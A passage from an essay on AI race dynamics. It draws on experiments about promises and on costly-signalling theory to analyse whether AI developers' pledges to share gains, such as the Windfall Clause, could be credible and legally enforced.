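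The results were less encouraging in a Manchester study, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), in which 160 volunteers played by computer. In half the sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time. Players always earned 1,000 points if both held back. In one game, a racer earned 800 whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to lie. When both players announced restraint, both then held back 137 times out of 148, or 93 percent. In a second game, a racer earned 900 against a player who held back and 700 against another racer, and so had a reason to lie, as in Aumann's objection. When both players announced restraint in this game, both held back only 32 times out of 130, or 25 percent.

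Charness repeated the second Manchester game in Barcelona, with a written message from one player, and both players held back in 84 percent of pairs. The payoffs alone can't explain the difference between the results in the two cities. Charness suggests that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more believable than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of their fellow players.

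In both places the listeners were right to respond as they did. The Barcelona senders kept their promises often enough to justify trust even at Aumann's threshold of 87.5 percent. In the second Manchester game, players who had exchanged promises of restraint held back only about half the time, so racing was the better response. A group's expectations about promises can therefore be self-fulfilling, and a pledger can't tell from the payoffs alone how its rival will respond to its promise.

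Removing the reason to lie didn't guarantee restraint either. In a third Manchester game, players who raced preferred their partners to race too, yet fewer than half of the announcements promised restraint. Clark and colleagues suspect that racing together, at 900, paid well enough that players didn't try for 1,000.

### Experiments on promises to share

A winner with no selfish reason to pay might still pay out of conscience. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment with pairs of students. The first student could take $5 for each of them or trust the second. The second could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. When the second student could send a written message beforehand, promises to cooperate made cooperation much more common.

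Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. In their model, cheating is worth 14 − 10gx to the second student, where g is his sensitivity to guilt and x is the probability that he thinks the first student assigns to his cooperating. Cooperating pays him $10, so he cooperates if gx exceeds 0.4. A promise works by raising x. If g is 0.5, for example, raising x from 0.6 to 0.9 changes his choice from cheating to cooperating.

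*Why Do People Keep Their Promises* (Vanberg, 2008) offers a different explanation, and its experiment resembles a gain-sharing pledge. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs before one member of each pair was randomly given control of the money, so both could promise to share before either knew who would be able to. The person in control could keep €14, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. In half the pairs, the computer then replaced the partner with someone from another pair and told only the person in control.

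People who had promised a partner they would share did so 73 percent of the time. When paired with a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, they shared only 54 percent of the time, although they thought the new partner expected about as much. Guilt over the partner's expectations therefore can't explain the gap, and people seem to care about keeping their own word.

This suggests that a pledge may weaken once the people who made it leave. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise is in much the same position as the students who faced someone else's partner. Those students shared about as often as those who had made no promise and kept their original partner, 52 percent of whom shared. Unlike the students, however, a company has legal duties and a public name that survive a change of management.

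Vanberg's figures also show how little a recipient could infer from a promise. Among people who kept their original partner, 85 percent of those who shared had promised to do so, but so had 69 percent of those who kept the money. A recipient who knew these figures would have put the chance that their partner would share at 69 percent before any message, 73 percent after a promise and 52 percent if no promise came. The absence of a promise was more informative than a promise because most people made one.

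The wording of a promise may also matter. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that students could only send or withhold. Behaviour was then much the same as when students could send no message. A standard pledge that every company signs unchanged may be closer to this ready-made promise than to a letter in the signer's own words.

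### Paying a competitor not to compete

The closest laboratory parallel to buying restraint in a race is Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013). In it, 104 American undergraduates played 30 rounds of the Tullock contest used earlier for A and B. In each round, they faced a randomly chosen opponent for a prize of 60 experimental francs. In theory, each player spends 15 francs and nets 15 on average.

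In some sessions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out. If the offer was binding, a player who accepted it could not compete, and the proposer took the prize. If it was non-binding, the recipient could take the money and compete anyway. The theory predicts binding offers of 15, which recipients always accept. It predicts no non-binding offers at all, because every recipient would pocket the payment and fight. The results were as follows:

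| | No offers possible | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Contests avoided | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Each player's spending, if they competed | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Proposer's average payoff | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Recipient's average payoff | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |

Without offers, students spent almost twice as much as the theory predicts and wasted nearly the whole prize. Binding offers recovered most of the loss, but recipients rejected about a third of them. The average rejected offer was 23.3, far more than the recipients could expect from a contest. Recipients accepted 17 percent of offers below 20, 69 percent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning for its own sake and that others resented an unequal split. An enforceable pledge may likewise fail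 if the rival finds the share insulting, so the smallest share that a rival would profit from accepting may not be enough.

Non-binding offers worked better than the theory predicts. About 69 percent of proposers offered something, and the pair's combined payoff rose from 1.4 to 18.7. Avoiding contests accounted for only 39 percent of this gain. The rest came from lower spending in the contests that went ahead, although the evidence for that reduction is statistically weak. When a recipient accepted a payment and competed anyway, the two players spent about 24 each on average, compared with nearly 28 after a rejected offer. Proposers who offered more also spent less themselves, which is consistent with offers signaling a wish to cooperate.

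Generous offers still didn't pay off for the proposer. A third of the non-binding offers between 20 and 40 francs led to peace. A proposer who offered 30 would end up with 30 if there was peace, and would otherwise lose the 30 and recover about 6 from the contest. At that rate of success, the proposer would lose about 6 francs on average.

The proposer in the experiment paid at once, and only the recipient could cheat. With a gain-sharing pledge, the pledger pays only after winning, so the rival has to hold back first and hope for the money later. The pledger may also doubt whether the rival is holding back. With doubts on both sides, a bare pledge might well avoid a smaller share of contests than the 14 percent avoided in the experiment.

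A believed pledge has the advantage over an advance payment that it lowers the recipient's stake in winning. A recipient who already has the money still gains the full 60 by winning, but one who receives a share only if it loses gains less. Kimbrough and Sheremeta make the related point that a non-binding offer would become effectively binding if the players had to compete for the payment along with the prize.

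### Promises for larger sums

The prize in that experiment was only $2, but contestants on the British television game show *Golden Balls* played for much larger sums. Two contestants secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each took half; if only one stole, that player took everything; if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found that contestants chose to split about 53 percent of the time, with jackpots averaging over $20,000.

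Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) found that contestants who made conditional or implied promises before choosing were less likely to split than those who promised outright. They suggest that people who mean to steal dislike telling a plain lie and prefer words they can later defend as true. Readers can look for the same difference in company pledges. "We will pay a fifth of our profits to the other signatories" leaves less room for a later excuse than "we believe that everyone should benefit".

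In one episode, a contestant announced that he would steal and then share the money after the show. His opponent protested but chose to split, and the contestant then split as well. If the opponent believed the threat, he had nothing to lose by splitting, because stealing would have left both with nothing. Few rivals in an AI race are in that position. In Aumann's game, a competitor that holds back against a racer gets 0 instead of the 7 it could have had by racing. A promise to win and then share should therefore persuade mainly rivals that have already given up hope of winning.

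### From individuals to companies and states

Companies do restrain one another with words. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is not self-signalling, because the firm would want its competitor to cut output even if it did not plan to cut its own. Antitrust law still discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think the evidence supports the law. Companies also pay competitors to wait. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that deals between patent holders and generic drug makers delayed generics by 17 months on average. But those deals relied on contracts, so they are closer to the binding offers.

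The students' scruples are less likely to carry over to companies. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment under a double-blind procedure meant to remove any concern about outside observers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original, which suggests that people kept their promises out of conscience. Someone who makes a promise on a company's behalf may need the agreement of a board and shareholders who feel no such obligation.

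Unlike the students, who were anonymous and changed partners every round, companies and states deal with each other repeatedly and under their own names. But a reputation for keeping promises would be worth much less to a company that had won a decisive advantage, so its record on ordinary promises is a poor guide to whether it would keep a promise to share the gains from AI.

The largest difference between states and the Barcelona students is how much they can lose by trusting the wrong party. A student who did so lost less than a dollar. If Aumann's payoffs stayed the same, except that a state that held back while its rival raced got −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be more than 98 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back. The Barcelona senders kept 94 percent of their promises, which would not have been reliable enough.

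## Choosing a cost that only a sincere pledger would pay

If a promise to share requires no sacrifice, a pretender can make it as easily as a sincere sharer. A pledger can try to show that it is sincere by making a sacrifice along with the promise, which economists call a costly signal. However large the sacrifice, a rival learns which type it faces only if a sincere sharer gains overall by making it and a pretender would lose.

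### The signalling condition

The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in 1973 for workers who want to show employers how able they are. In his example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1, and it makes neither more productive. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 units of education, an able worker pays 0.75 to gain 1, while a less able worker would have to pay 1.5 for the same gain. Only the able workers study, so employers can rely on the qualification as a sign of ability.

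A pledger can use an irrevocable gift in the same way. Suppose the rival's trust is worth 30 to A, whether A is sincere or pretending. The gift costs a pretender its full value but costs a sincere sharer only half, because a sincere sharer values the recipients' gains half as much as its own. The table is based on three assumptions: the rival initially thinks the two types are equally likely, partial trust is worth proportionally less, and the rival treats anyone who refuses to give as a pretender.

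| Size of gift | Pretender's net gain if fully trusted | Sincere sharer's net gain if fully trusted | Who gives | Rival's confidence in a giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | Both types | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | All sincere sharers, half of pretenders | 67% |
| 40 | −10 | 10 | Only sincere sharers | 100% |
| 70 | −40 | −5 | Nobody | – |

Any gift between 30 and 60 separates the types, because sincere sharers will give it and pretenders won't. The smallest gift that works is just over 30, which costs a sincere sharer about 15. A gift of 20 does not separate them, but the rival still learns something from it. If every pretender gave 20, the rival would be no more confident than before, and the trust a giver earned would be worth only 15. Some pretenders therefore don't give, which makes a gift better evidence of sincerity and raises the value of that trust to exactly 20.

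The range of useful gifts depends on how much a sincere sharer cares about the recipients. If it values their gains at a tenth of its own instead of half, only gifts between 30 and 33.3 distinguish it from a pretender. If it doesn't care about them at all, and would share only because it keeps its word, a gift costs it as much as it costs a pretender, so no gift can distinguish the two.

Trust may also be worth more to a pretender than to a sincere sharer, because a pretender that wins keeps the whole prize. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, in which A promised B 20, B's trust is worth about 5.6 to a pretender and 4.4 to a sincere sharer. The gift then has to exceed 5.6 to deter a pretender, and a sincere sharer will give that much only if it values the recipients' gains at more than about a fifth of its own.

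Even a gift that only a generous company would make may not show a rival that the company will share with it. A large donation to hospitals identifies companies that care about patients, but such a company might still intend to share nothing with a competitor. The gift is better evidence that the pledge is sincere if both go to the same recipients. But if the recipient is the rival, it can spend the gift on racing.

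### Why promises payable on victory attract likely losers

A promise to pay after winning fails Spence's condition if nothing enforces it, because it costs a sincere sharer more than a pretender. A pretender never intends to pay, so the promise costs it nothing. A sincere sharer with an even chance of winning expects to pay 10 on a promise of 20, which is a net cost of 5 once it counts the recipients' gains.

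If a court could make either type pay, the promise's expected cost to a pretender would depend on its chance of winning. At even odds, a pretender would expect to pay half of what it promised, so it would have to promise more than 60 for the cost to exceed the 30 that trust is worth. At a 5 percent chance, it would have to promise more than 600, which is six times the whole prize. A company that is far behind therefore can't prove its sincerity this way, however much it promises.

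A promise to share the gains from AI costs least for companies that expect to lose the race. An enforceable pledge of 20 has an expected cost of 1 for a company with a 5 percent chance of winning, and 10 for one with a 50 percent chance. If five companies have chances of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent, and signing brings each of them goodwill worth 5, the four laggards will sign because the pledge costs them between 1 and 4. The leader won't, because it would cost 10. Without the company most likely to win, the recipients can expect 10 from the scheme instead of 20. Insurers face the same problem, known as adverse selection, when the people keenest to buy a policy are those most likely to claim on it.

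By signing, a firm may therefore reveal that it is weaker than firms that refuse. That information could itself affect the race, although the earlier models give conflicting results on whether it is safer for rivals to know one another's capabilities. Bova and colleagues did not model this kind of signalling, but they hope to find mechanisms that would persuade firms to join even when joining reveals their capabilities.

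One remedy is to sign early. If the five companies had signed when each still expected a 20 percent chance, the pledge would have cost each of them 4, and all five would have joined for goodwill worth 5. A cash gift also avoids the problem, because it costs the same whatever the giver's chances.

A company may also refuse to pledge for a more innocent reason. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) studies signaling when the receiver already has some imperfect information about the senders. Medium-quality senders may then signal to distinguish themselves from low-quality ones, while the best senders don't signal and rely on what the receiver already knows. A company with a long record of sharing might stay out of a pledge for this reason. If the strongest company hasn't signed, a judge can't tell from that alone whether it is insincere, confident of winning, or relying on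 its reputation.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and two further kinds

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands, by doing something that will make it costly to back down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's pair differ in two respects at once: when the sender pays, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining the two respects in every way gives four kinds of cost. Forms of gain-sharing pledge fit under each:

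| | Owed whatever the pledger does later | Depends on whether the pledger keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | **Sunk cost:** an irrevocable gift, or the publication of a valuable discovery | **Reducible cost:** a deposit that comes back once the pledger has shared |
| Paid later | **Instalment cost:** yearly payments to a fund, or the upkeep of a computing centre for the recipients | **Tied hands:** a contract with a penalty for not paying, or a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

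A sunk cost can show whether a pledger is sincere, but it doesn't bind the pledger to keep the promise. Having given away 40, A has no additional reason to pay a further 20 after winning.

A tied-hands pledge instead penalizes the pledger for breaking it. Suppose an outside party will fine A 25 if A wins and does not pay B the promised 20. A pretender that won would rather pay 20 than 25, so it would keep the promise. With even odds of winning, the promise costs it 10 on average, which is less than the trust is worth, so a pretender would still sign. B can't tell a sincere pledger from a pretender, but it doesn't need to, because either would pay if it won. The Windfall Clause belongs in this category if a court can enforce it. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor does too, although the only penalty for breaking it may be embarrassment.

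A leader who ties their hands by making it damaging to back down from a threat against another state may end up fighting. Fearon's analysis suggests that this carries a greater risk of war than using sunk costs. In a gain-sharing pledge, tying hands has a useful effect because it makes payment more likely.

Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base on an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and running it, at an estimated $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. A rival should discount instalments because they lie in the future and the sender may stop paying them. Regular payments from a leading state to a laggard would have the same weakness, so they need a penalty for stopping or something else that binds the leader to keep paying. Instalments are more believable when stopping would cost as much as continuing, as with a facility that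 is expensive to dismantle.

A reducible cost makes it easier for the sender to do what it said it would do. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have meant fewer deaths in a war without making the United States more likely to win it. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. That report was among the main intelligence Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

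A pledger could also build the system for paying recipients before it has anything to pay out. A sincere pledger would need the system eventually and so loses little by building it early, while a pretender would be paying for something it never meant to use. But a cheap system would be a weak signal, because spending a few million dollars on software would not deter a pretender with billions at stake.

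Designers therefore need to decide whether they want to learn about the pledger or to bind it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them, and applies the distinction to the institutions that states join. Joining a benefit-sharing body might signal that a state is sincere, or might commit the state by making it harder to withdraw its share later.

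### Reassuring a distrustful state

Fearon was writing about threats, where the sender wants to look willing to fight, but a state that promises to share its gains wants to look safe to cooperate with. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem of reassurance, using the end of the Cold War as a leading case. In Kydd's account, each state would cooperate with a trustworthy partner but fears that the other would exploit it. A trustworthy state can show that it is trustworthy by making a concession that an exploitative state would find too risky, as Mikhail Gorbachev did when he cut Soviet forces in Europe.

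A concession can show which type a sender is even if the sender places no value on the other side's gains. Suppose a state can win its neighbour's trust, which is worth 30 to it, by scrapping some missiles. A state that keeps the missiles only for defence loses 10 by scrapping them, while one that plans to attack loses 40 because it needs them for the plan. Only the defensive state will scrap them. A pledger in an AI race should likewise look for something to give up that a pretender would need and a sincere sharer could do without. For example, a state that meant to dominate others would lose more by admitting a rival's inspectors to its military AI projects than a state with no such plans would.

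Fear can stop a state from making even a useful concession. If the defensive state thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour will exploit the missing missiles and inflict a further loss of 60, its expected loss from scrapping them rises from 10 to 40. It then keeps them and looks just like an aggressor. Two states can remain stuck this way even though both would gladly have cooperated.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation, with only a hazy private memory of the last encounter. When the cost of sending a reassuring message falls in a middle range, peaceable members sometimes send one, but only after an alarming encounter. These messages can prevent needless wars, but they can also prolong a stalemate once violence has begun. The timing of a reassuring gesture may therefore matter as much as its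 cost.

In an experiment in Quek (2013), *Rationalist Causes of War*, war was much less common when one side made a concession that limited what it could do later. Pairs drawn from 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bargained over 10 points in two stages. If they went to war in the first stage, each side would get 5 points. In the second stage, one side would grow stronger and could seize 7, so the other had reason to fight early. The rising side could give up its future advantage by cutting its military investment. About half did, and war followed in 20 percent of those cases, compared with 77 percent when the rising side made no cut.

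Making the cut probably caused most of the drop in fighting, though the students chose whether to make it, and those who did may have been more peaceable to begin with. If that were the whole explanation, the students who made no cut should have fought unusually often. But they fought 77 percent of the time, almost the same as the 75 percent in another group that had no chance to make a cut.

### What senders pay and receivers notice

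In the same research, costs that only reveal the sender's type worked less well. Quek ran a game in which a sender threatened to fight for a prize and a receiver chose whether to confront the sender or stay out. Some senders were resolved and would fight, while others were bluffing. Senders could attach a 2-point cost to the threat. A resolved sender could gain 6 points by scaring the receiver off, but a bluffer could gain only 1, so paying 2 never made sense for a bluffer. In theory, every resolved sender pays, no bluffer does, and receivers stay out only when they see a costly threat.

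Among 112 senders recruited online, 30 percent of resolved senders paid the cost, compared with 11 percent of bluffers. In a laboratory version with the MIT students, the figures were 49 and 10 percent. Resolved senders paid more often, as the theory predicts, but most of them didn't use a signal that should have identified them. A rival that treated the absence of a costly signal as proof of bad faith would often have been wrong.

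The receivers departed further from the theory, because attaching a cost to the threat had no significant effect on how often they stayed out. They would have earned more by staying out when the threat was costly and confronting when it was free. Three-quarters of the costly threats in the pool that online receivers faced came from resolved senders, so confronting one was worth 4 points on average and staying out was worth 6. Only a third of the free threats came from resolved senders, and confronting a free threat was worth 7.3 points. The published article, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), describes this as a gap between senders and receivers. Because of this gap, a pledger could make the right sacrifice and gain nothing from it.

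In the experiment reported in *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied how much effort it took to send a promise. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not believe that the more laborious promises were more likely to be honest. They seem to have been responding to the effort for some other reason, perhaps as a courtesy. Making a promise harder to send evidently doesn't make people reason like the employers in Spence's model.

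### Comparing the four kinds of cost

To compare the kinds of cost, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

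| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no better than none. Ratings were slightly lower with a low cost, but those differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a larger one. A token donation might be worse than no donation if everyone knows that the pledger could have afforded much more.

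Unlike the other costs, a reducible cost made the threat more believable even when it was low. Respondents may have found it easy to see why a country would carry out a threat to get its money back. High instalment costs did not make the threat significantly more believable than no cost did, which fits the idea that people discount future payments.

Comparisons between the rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. The no-cost threat was the same in all four surveys, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone made a bigger difference than the highest tied-hands cost did. The scenario was also a threat of war, and respondents had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. The surveys support trying out deposits and similar arrangements more than they help predict how much trust those arrangements would earn.

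Politicians may respond much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians judged a state to be, as they did for ordinary citizens. In Quek's game, by contrast, costs had no significant effect on receivers, but those receivers had to act on a signal with money at stake, while survey respondents only had to judge it. A designer who relied on surveys alone could overestimate how far a rival would change its conduct.

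### When the audience already distrusts the pledger

In the simplest signalling models, everyone who sees a signal draws the same conclusion from it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested that assumption with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least. The signals therefore drove opinions further apart, although the models predict that opinions will converge.

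This is a serious problem for a pledge that aims to slow a race, because the officials it most needs to persuade already expect the worst of the pledger. Their doubt may be rational, since someone who is 95 percent sure that the pledger is a pretender needs much stronger evidence than someone who is undecided. If a sincere sharer is four times as likely as a pretender to make a certain gift, the gift raises an undecided observer's confidence that the pledger is sincere from 50 to 80 percent, but a sceptic's only from 5 to 17. The sceptic in this example still becomes more confident, but Kertzer and colleagues attribute their results to motivated scepticism, a tendency to dismiss information that doesn't fit one's broader beliefs, which a larger gift may not overcome.

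Groups may be harder to persuade than individuals. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less after receiving new information. Cabinets and company boards usually decide as groups, so experiments on individuals may overstate how quickly a signal would change a rival's policy.

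A pledger could choose a signal that the sceptics have said would convince them. It could also rely less on persuasion and more on arrangements that would make even an insincere pledger pay. Kertzer and colleagues conclude more generally that a sender has to know something about its audience's outlook.

### Applying costly signals to AI

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI in a study for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They were interested in how governments and companies could reveal their intentions and avoid misunderstandings, rather than in sharing gains. Their examples were:

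| Kind of cost | Examples for AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Investment in models whose workings people can understand, participation in setting standards |

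These are useful candidate signals, but few clearly meet Spence's condition. A licence fee costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. A policy statement binds a government only if someone will penalise it for breaking its word. Chip accounting looks more promising, because a developer that planned to break a promise of restraint would have more to hide. Investment in understandable models may also cost a careful developer less, since it would want to understand its models anyway.

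The CSET study covers military AI, governments' promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' releases of large language models. It warns that signals can be costly in ways the sender did not intend. For example, by tying AI to democratic values, the United States could alienate partners that don't share those values and be accused of hypocrisy. Companies may also see costs differently from governments, and their interests may conflict with those of their home state, so a Chinese official who sees an American company make a large sacrifice may learn little about what the US government would do. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggest trying out costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. A pledger would then learn how the other side saw its gesture before committing to it.

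The size of the gift may be the largest obstacle for a company. In the contest for a prize of 100, a pretender gained 5.6 if others believed its pledge to share 20. If the prize were a trillion dollars, a gift would have to exceed $56 billion to distinguish a sincere company from a pretender, and the company would have to make it before winning anything. It would then have less to spend on safety and on staying ahead, so the gift could help a less scrupulous competitor win.

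A gift of shares would not use up cash. With the contest's figures, a pretender would lose by giving away more than about 18 percent of its shares, provided it could not take them back or dilute them later. A sincere sharer that valued the recipients' gains at half its own could give away as much as 44 percent and still come out ahead. Even a sincere sharer that cared nothing for the recipients could give away up to 22 percent, because its shares are worth less when it will hand over part of the prize.

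## Binding a company to pay after it has won

A company that promises to share its gains from AI needs its rivals to hold back only until it wins. After that, it does better by keeping all the gains, as in the earlier model of a Windfall Clause.

Some winners offer to share their gains. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, in 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million francs for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits. A company with a decisive advantage in AI might not fear criticism or nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research in which people committed more to charity before they knew whether they would win money than winners gave afterwards.

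A company should therefore bind itself early if it wants rivals to believe its promise. It can sign a contract, hand over assets in advance, or let its rivals become part-owners.

### The Windfall Clause as a contract

The Windfall Clause of 2020 is a contract between an AI firm and a distributor, a body that would spend the money for the public good. What the firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration:

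| Part of the firm's profits, measured against world output | Share of that part the firm pays |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The paper's worked example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1 percent of world output, then 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It pays $488 billion in total, just under a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, and only Saudi Aramco's estimated profits exceeded 0.1 percent.

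Payments start well below the level of a true windfall, which O'Keefe and colleagues put at about 1 percent of world output. The small early payments would give the distributor practice and would be evidence in any later lawsuit that the firm had meant to be bound.

Even if the distributor passed the whole payment in the worked example to a rival, the rival's stake would fall by only a tenth. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, each side would then spend 22.6 instead of 25. But the share of profits a firm owes rises with its profits, and a firm whose profits reached half of world output would owe 44 percent of them.

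### Whether the contract would hold

The firm's shareholders might object that the directors had no right to give so much away. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts usually defer to directors' business judgement but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. Their guide to what is reasonable is a tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of taxable income. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit.

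O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching the position in the worked example and would then owe $488 billion every year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time although they later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

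This defence is weakest for the companies that matter most in a race. By the same method, a firm with a 50% chance of starting those payments in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion, which no board could present as an ordinary donation. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that firms will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. But once a firm has signed, its shareholders would probably have only three years to sue, starting at the signing rather than the first large payment. *England & Wales & Windfalls* entirely dismisses the worry about directors' duties under English law.

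The firm itself might refuse to pay. American courts will generally enforce a promise if the other side gives something in return, so the distributor could agree to set up programmes and publicise the firm's generosity. Many courts will enforce even a one-sided promise to a charity, although courts in California and New York also require that someone has acted on it.

The distributor might win in court and still not recover the full amount. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a developer that breaks the agreement shortly before its breakthrough. A judge who doubted that a windfall was coming might treat the distributor's loss as "remote speculation" and award little. The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but not if the distributor had given nothing in return, or if the order would force the developer to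 break a contract with an innocent buyer. It might also refuse because it considered damages an adequate remedy.

Refusing to pay could then be more profitable than paying. If the firm in the worked example thought it had a 70 percent chance of losing in court and expected legal fees of $1 billion, refusing would cost it $343 billion on average, compared with $488 billion for paying. A heavy fine for refusing would remove this incentive, but English courts won't enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. The law student suggests that experts chosen in advance could set the damages, but warns that the developer would want AI sceptics on the panel.

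A firm could also sell its technology to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the firm would gain nothing by this, because the sale price counts as profit under the clause. But under the clause's brackets, a firm that sold early in 2060 for a profit of $250 billion would owe nothing, and the buyer could go on to earn trillions. A careful drafter would forbid any sale unless the buyer also accepted the clause.

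A rival could read a published contract before deciding whether to slow down, though checking the firm's profits later is a separate problem. The rival could not normally enforce a contract it hadn't signed, and the firm and the distributor could agree to weaken the terms. O'Keefe and colleagues describe addressing a similar problem in charities by giving a named outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them. The firm could give its rivals that right and require their consent to any change in the contract.

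All of this assumes the winner still obeys courts. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a firm with large obligations under the clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

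Those measures might restrain a very rich company, but they would be little use against the kind of winner described in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. It speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise an army and disarm every other military power. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down in return for a contractual share of the gains, however large.

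### How courts have treated patent pledges

Lawsuits over companies' public promises about their patents give some idea of how a court might treat a gain-sharing pledge. When a patent covers part of a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, the owner usually promises the standards body that it will license the patent to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Courts have enforced these promises for companies that were not parties to them. In 2015, for example, a US appeals court upheld the roughly $14.5 million awarded to Microsoft after Motorola broke its promises to two standards bodies.

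A promise by the vaccine maker Moderna turned out to be much weaker. In October 2020, Moderna announced that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic against companies making vaccines to fight it. In March 2022 it issued an update that it interpreted as limiting the promise to vaccines meant for 92 low- and middle-income countries. That September it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. Sales of their competing vaccine had passed $75 billion by mid-2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*.

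The High Court of Justice considered the pledge in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024). Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge was an offer, that they had accepted it by making vaccines, and that Moderna therefore could not withdraw it. But they admitted that they had not relied on it. They had picked their vaccine for final trials and agreed to supply the United Kingdom with 30 million doses about three months before Moderna made the pledge.

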